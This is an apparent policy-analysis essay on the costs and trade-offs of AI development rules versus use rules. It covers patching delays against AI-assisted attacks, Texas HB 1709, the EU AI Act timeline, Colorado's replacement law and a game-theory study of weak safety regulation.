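
AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws, but defenders also have to repair them. Which side gains more therefore depends largely on how quickly targets can install the repairs.

Microsoft owns its code, employs thousands of engineers and can send updates to customers automatically. A hospital buys its software from dozens of suppliers. Some of that software runs on scanners and monitors that staff can't switch off during the day, and the supplier may have stopped issuing updates. A small water company may have one person who looks after its computers alongside other duties.

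Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using. The data came from February 2026, before the summer's surge in patches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) cites a median of 43 days from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, up from 32 the year before.

Attackers often move faster than defenders. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security firm Rapid7 reports that 71 percent of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two firms observe different attacks, and their figures are hard to reconcile. But if criminals start using a flaw 7 days after disclosure and a hospital fixes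 it on day 87, the hospital is exposed for 80 days.

Cheaper attacks also make smaller victims worth attacking. Suppose a small clinic would pay a $10,000 ransom and an attack has a 5 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $500, so an attack that takes $5,000 of an expert's time would lose money on average. AISI calculated that one attempt by an AI model costs about $85, and at that price attacking the clinic is profitable if the chance of success is above 0.85 percent. Moody's likewise expects small and medium-sized companies to become more attractive targets, but it warns that organisations with very large networks are also exposed because they have more places to attack.

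Defenders of industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities, will get some help. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes an October programme in which Anthropic works with 11 firms that protect these systems. Anthropic will also agree to longer deadlines for critical infrastructure that its operators can't repair in 30 days. Operators need the extra time, but someone else could find the flaw before they repair it.

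For water and healthcare organisations, recovering well may matter more than keeping every intruder out. Geller (2026) reports in *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings* that the rating agency advises them that resilience, not prevention, is the key to keeping a strong credit rating.

### What would change people's minds

Opponents of restricting development can cite the Hong trial and the small share of flaws that attackers exploit. Garrity concludes that AI's effect on security has been "real but modest" and that wider access to advanced models is more likely to help defenders. This is a reasonable reading of the first half of 2026. It would be much harder to defend if exploited flaws rose as fast as published ones, or if a larger trial with current models found that AI doubled or tripled the share of beginners who finish.

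Supporters of development rules emphasise that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect, that the models have since improved, and that Anthropic is less sure than it used to be that they fall short of CB-2. They don't want to wait for better evidence, because the clearest evidence would be an epidemic. But legislators can do little with a position that no result could weaken. If a trial with 350 people in each group and the best models of 2026, again without filters, found almost no benefit, the case for restricting development because of lone amateurs would lose most of its force. Testing the case based on well-resourced groups would require a trial with trained biologists.

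The key finding for supporters of access controls is that Anthropic considers Mythos 5 dangerous without safeguards but still sells a safeguarded version to the public. They should reconsider if outside testers regularly get dangerous help from it despite the safeguards, or if an open-weight model reaches CB-1.

The long patching times support the case for strengthening defences, but they also show how much defences still need to improve. A useful test would be to give a few hundred hospitals money for security staff and offline backups, and compare them with similar hospitals that got nothing. If the funded hospitals patched no faster and lost as many days of care to attacks as the others, the remaining option would be to keep the most capable tools away from attackers for as long as possible.

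## What each kind of rule costs, and who pays

Keeping capable tools away from attackers also keeps them from some honest customers, and every other kind of rule has its own drawbacks. Some rules on use are lighter than development rules because they leave engineers alone, but opponents of development rules often wrongly assume that this is true of all of them.

A law against extortion costs an honest company almost nothing, because a firm that protects hospitals doesn't have to prove that it isn't extorting them. Taxpayers bear most of the cost. In the earlier example, 10,000 fraudsters stole $100 million in a year. If each investigation and trial costs $20,000, prosecuting all of them would cost $200 million, twice what they stole. The prosecutions may still be worthwhile if they deter other people.

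Other use rules require companies to do paperwork before they use AI, and these can cost more in total than rules for developers.

### A job advert in Texas

Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, as an example of the problem. It would have applied a form of civil rights law to companies that develop, distribute or use AI. All of them would have had to write a risk management plan and an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines how a system might affect people. These requirements would have covered every use of AI to make a decision that could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services, such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities, such as jobs.

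Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such documents may be sensible when an insurer uses software to rule on claims. But the bill defined a decision as anything that could materially affect the outcome, which would include many small choices along the way. If a company advertises a job on social media, for example, the network's algorithm chooses who sees the advert, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. So the company would plausibly have had to write a plan and an assessment for its use of social media. The same might have applied if a manager had used a chatbot to draft the advert. A judge could have rejected this reading as absurd, but a company could not have relied on that.

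Their example features a small business, but the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. Well over 99 percent of American businesses are small by the agency's usual measure, and only about 20,000 have 500 or more employees. If half of those 20,000 used AI in ways the bill covered, it would have applied to 10,000 companies, compared with the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count at the frontier.

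If a development rule costs each of ten frontier firms $10 million a year, the total is $100 million a year. A use rule that covers 10,000 companies costs the same if each spends $10,000 a year, the price of 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour.

The effects would have gone beyond paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some companies would have avoided AI altogether and others would have let only senior managers decide how to use it. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a new general-purpose technology brings most of its economic benefits when many people find their own uses for it. Developers would also have lost customers, so a rule on use can burden development as well.

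However, HB 1709 was meant to prevent discrimination, and a law against misuse would not necessarily impose the same burden. Employers often discriminate without intending to, so a law covering unintentional discrimination has to make ordinary companies examine ordinary decisions, whereas a law against misuse can be limited to people who intend harm. Texas later adopted a much narrower act, in force since January 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying AI with the aim of inciting people to commit crimes, which should not concern a company placing a job advert.

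### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act has rules on both development and use, but Article 2 exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore build an experimental model without meeting the Act's requirements.

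The exemption helps a commercial developer less. A company that wants to sell a system must eventually show how it trained and tested the system, so it has to keep suitable records from the start. The developer of a very large model may also have to notify the Commission before training ends.

The Act's main duties start on different dates, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them:

| Part of the Act | Main requirements | Who must comply | Applies from |
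|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Do not sell or use certain systems | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025, with additions on December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it and protect it from theft | Providers | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |
| High-risk uses, stand-alone systems | Manage risks, check training data, ensure accuracy and security | Mostly providers | December 2, 2027 |
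| High-risk uses, systems built into products | The same | Mostly providers | August 2, 2028 |

The prohibited practices include scoring people on their social behaviour and building facial recognition databases from photographs scraped off the internet. The December additions cover sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from selling a system designed to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. A teenager who uses a nudify app privately is not a deployer under the Act, so the police would need to rely on criminal law.

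High-risk uses include sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The rules for these uses depend on what a system is for, but the company that develops it must do most of the work to comply. A start-up that sells CV-sorting software has to manage its risks and check its training data, while the employer that buys it has fewer duties. Calling this part of the Act a use rule is therefore misleading without saying who has to comply.

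The duties for general-purpose models apply however customers use the models. Williams and colleagues consider the developers of these models a sensible place to start, because they are generally well resourced and can take effective measures. All developers must give certain customers information about the model. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them and provide adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission began enforcing these rules in August 2026.

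The high-risk rules were also due to start that month for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them by 16 months. The technical standards on how to comply were late, and the EU acknowledged in the July regulation that this and other delays had made the burden "heavier than expected". The EU therefore had its rules for a small number of model developers running while it was still preparing those for the much larger number of companies that sell or use high-risk systems.

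Published estimates of the Act's costs vary widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 percent of development costs. These two limits are equal only for a system that costs about €2.4 million to develop. For a €200,000 system, 17 percent is €34,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent figure to a 2021 study, which predates the duties legislators added for general-purpose models. Neither figure is an estimate of what those duties cost a frontier developer, so they can't show which half of the Act is more expensive.

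*Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that high compliance costs also encourage companies to get around the Act, while fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue encourage them to obey its letter. For instance, a company might market a tool that ranks job applicants as one that only organises their files.

Users can lose out too. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. A development rule that costs a company little may still deprive its customers of a useful product, a loss that estimates of compliance costs leave out.

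### Colorado repeals its law

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Like HB 1709, it was mainly about discrimination. According to Byte Back (2026), critics immediately objected that the law was too broad, burdened businesses that adopt AI, and left them uncertain about how to comply. The legislature postponed the law until June 30, 2026, then replaced it about six weeks before that date.

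Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, requires transparency and documentation, and gives the people affected certain rights. Companies no longer have to conduct impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and no longer have a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

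Even Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). But the old law never took effect, so nobody measured what it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented. Goodwin also links the change to wider worries about overregulation and to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The repeal is good evidence that broad use rules are hard to keep in place, but weaker evidence that they are too expensive.

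Some scholars still think regulation should target use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call general-purpose models a "poor regulatory target". The same model can screen tenants, draft contracts and write children's stories, and each use raises different concerns. A rule for the model can't reflect those differences and has to rely on technical measures such as training compute, so they expect it to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate particular uses and their effects, and also look for ways outside the AI system to prevent harm.

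This objection works well against a single rule meant to cover both biased lending and bad legal advice. It is less persuasive for the worst kinds of misuse, because they depend on a few identifiable abilities. A legislator worried about engineered viruses can require a developer to test whether a model can help make one, without predicting what the model will do in a bank or a school.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

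Many AI products involve two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it to a particular field. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets rules for one or both companies. They find that a weak rule for only the company that adapts the model can make the final product less safe.

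The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and makes it safe to some degree, or drops out.
4. The specialist adapts the model and may make it safer, or drops out.

If either company drops out, both get nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose the developer raises safety from zero to *g*, the specialist raises it further to *s*, and they split a revenue of *s* equally. Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes:

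Developer's profit = *s*/2 − *g*²

Specialist's profit = *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49 and places no requirement on the developer. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.49, because the developer can now do no safety work, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist still earns a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it is better off.

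The table gives the results for this rule and two others:

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

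With these numbers, setting the specialist's minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and setting it between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. The equal split keeps the arithmetic simple. In the paper's own example, the companies also renegotiate their shares after the rule is announced, and safety again ends at 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that backfires if it applies only to the specialist and both companies get a share of the revenue. A minimum at or above that level cannot backfire, but it may still leave the specialist worse off. When the specialist must reach 0.60, the product becomes safer, but the developer takes all the profit.

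Rules that bind both the developer and the specialist can leave everyone better off. Both companies would earn more if both did more safety work, but once the developer has done its share, the specialist gains by doing less than it promised. A legal minimum prevents the specialist from cutting back. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

The result is more relevant to accidents than to misuse, because it depends on customers paying for safety. A hospital may well pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer medical errors. It is less likely to pay more for one that extortionists can't use against other people. If safeguards against misuse bring in no revenue, neither company in the economic model provides any without regulation, so a weak rule can't reduce them. In reality, developers do build such safeguards, partly to protect their reputations.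 If a law made only the companies that build apps responsible for blocking misuse, a developer might leave the filtering to them.

The AI Act partly avoids this problem by giving duties to both sides. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must supply it with documentation and technical access. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A large developer could put this in its terms and leave a small specialist to work out the risks alone.

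### Small firms and concentrated power

Perault's worry that development rules favour companies with large legal departments is reasonable. Legislators can exempt small developers, as SB 53 does from its heavier duties, but the rules may still affect small companies indirectly. Williams and colleagues warn that if the law makes the original developer responsible for how others modify its model, the developer may forbid useful changes. A three-person start-up that adapts models for rural clinics would then have no model to adapt, even though the law placed no duties on it.

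Use rules cause a similar problem for small deployers. A €20,000 assessment takes 10 percent of a clinic's €200,000 technology budget, but 0.01 percent of a hospital chain's €200 million. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* notes that small companies and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act. Software meant to identify their obligations has appeared as a cheaper alternative to lawyers, and it could reduce this disadvantage if it becomes reliable.

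The EU has tried to help in other ways. Small companies get training, advice and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). The Act also lets them submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, an option the EU extended to somewhat larger companies in July 2026. These measures are useful, but small companies still have to find time for the paperwork. Many small deployers will probably buy from a big supplier that promises to handle compliance, so use rules can also strengthen the largest AI companies.

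Both approaches can also concentrate political power. When a law applies to ten developers, the agency that supervises them can affect everyone who uses their models, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The developers also have a strong incentive to influence the agency. Rules on use divide the work among more regulators and courts, which makes it harder for any one of them to control the technology.

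But a broad use rule gives officials a different kind of power, which is to choose whom to punish. If HB 1709 had become law, thousands of companies might have broken it by advertising jobs without an impact assessment. The state could not have pursued them all, so officials could have picked the ones they disliked. A law against using AI for extortion gives officials much less of this power, because few honest companies come close to breaking it.
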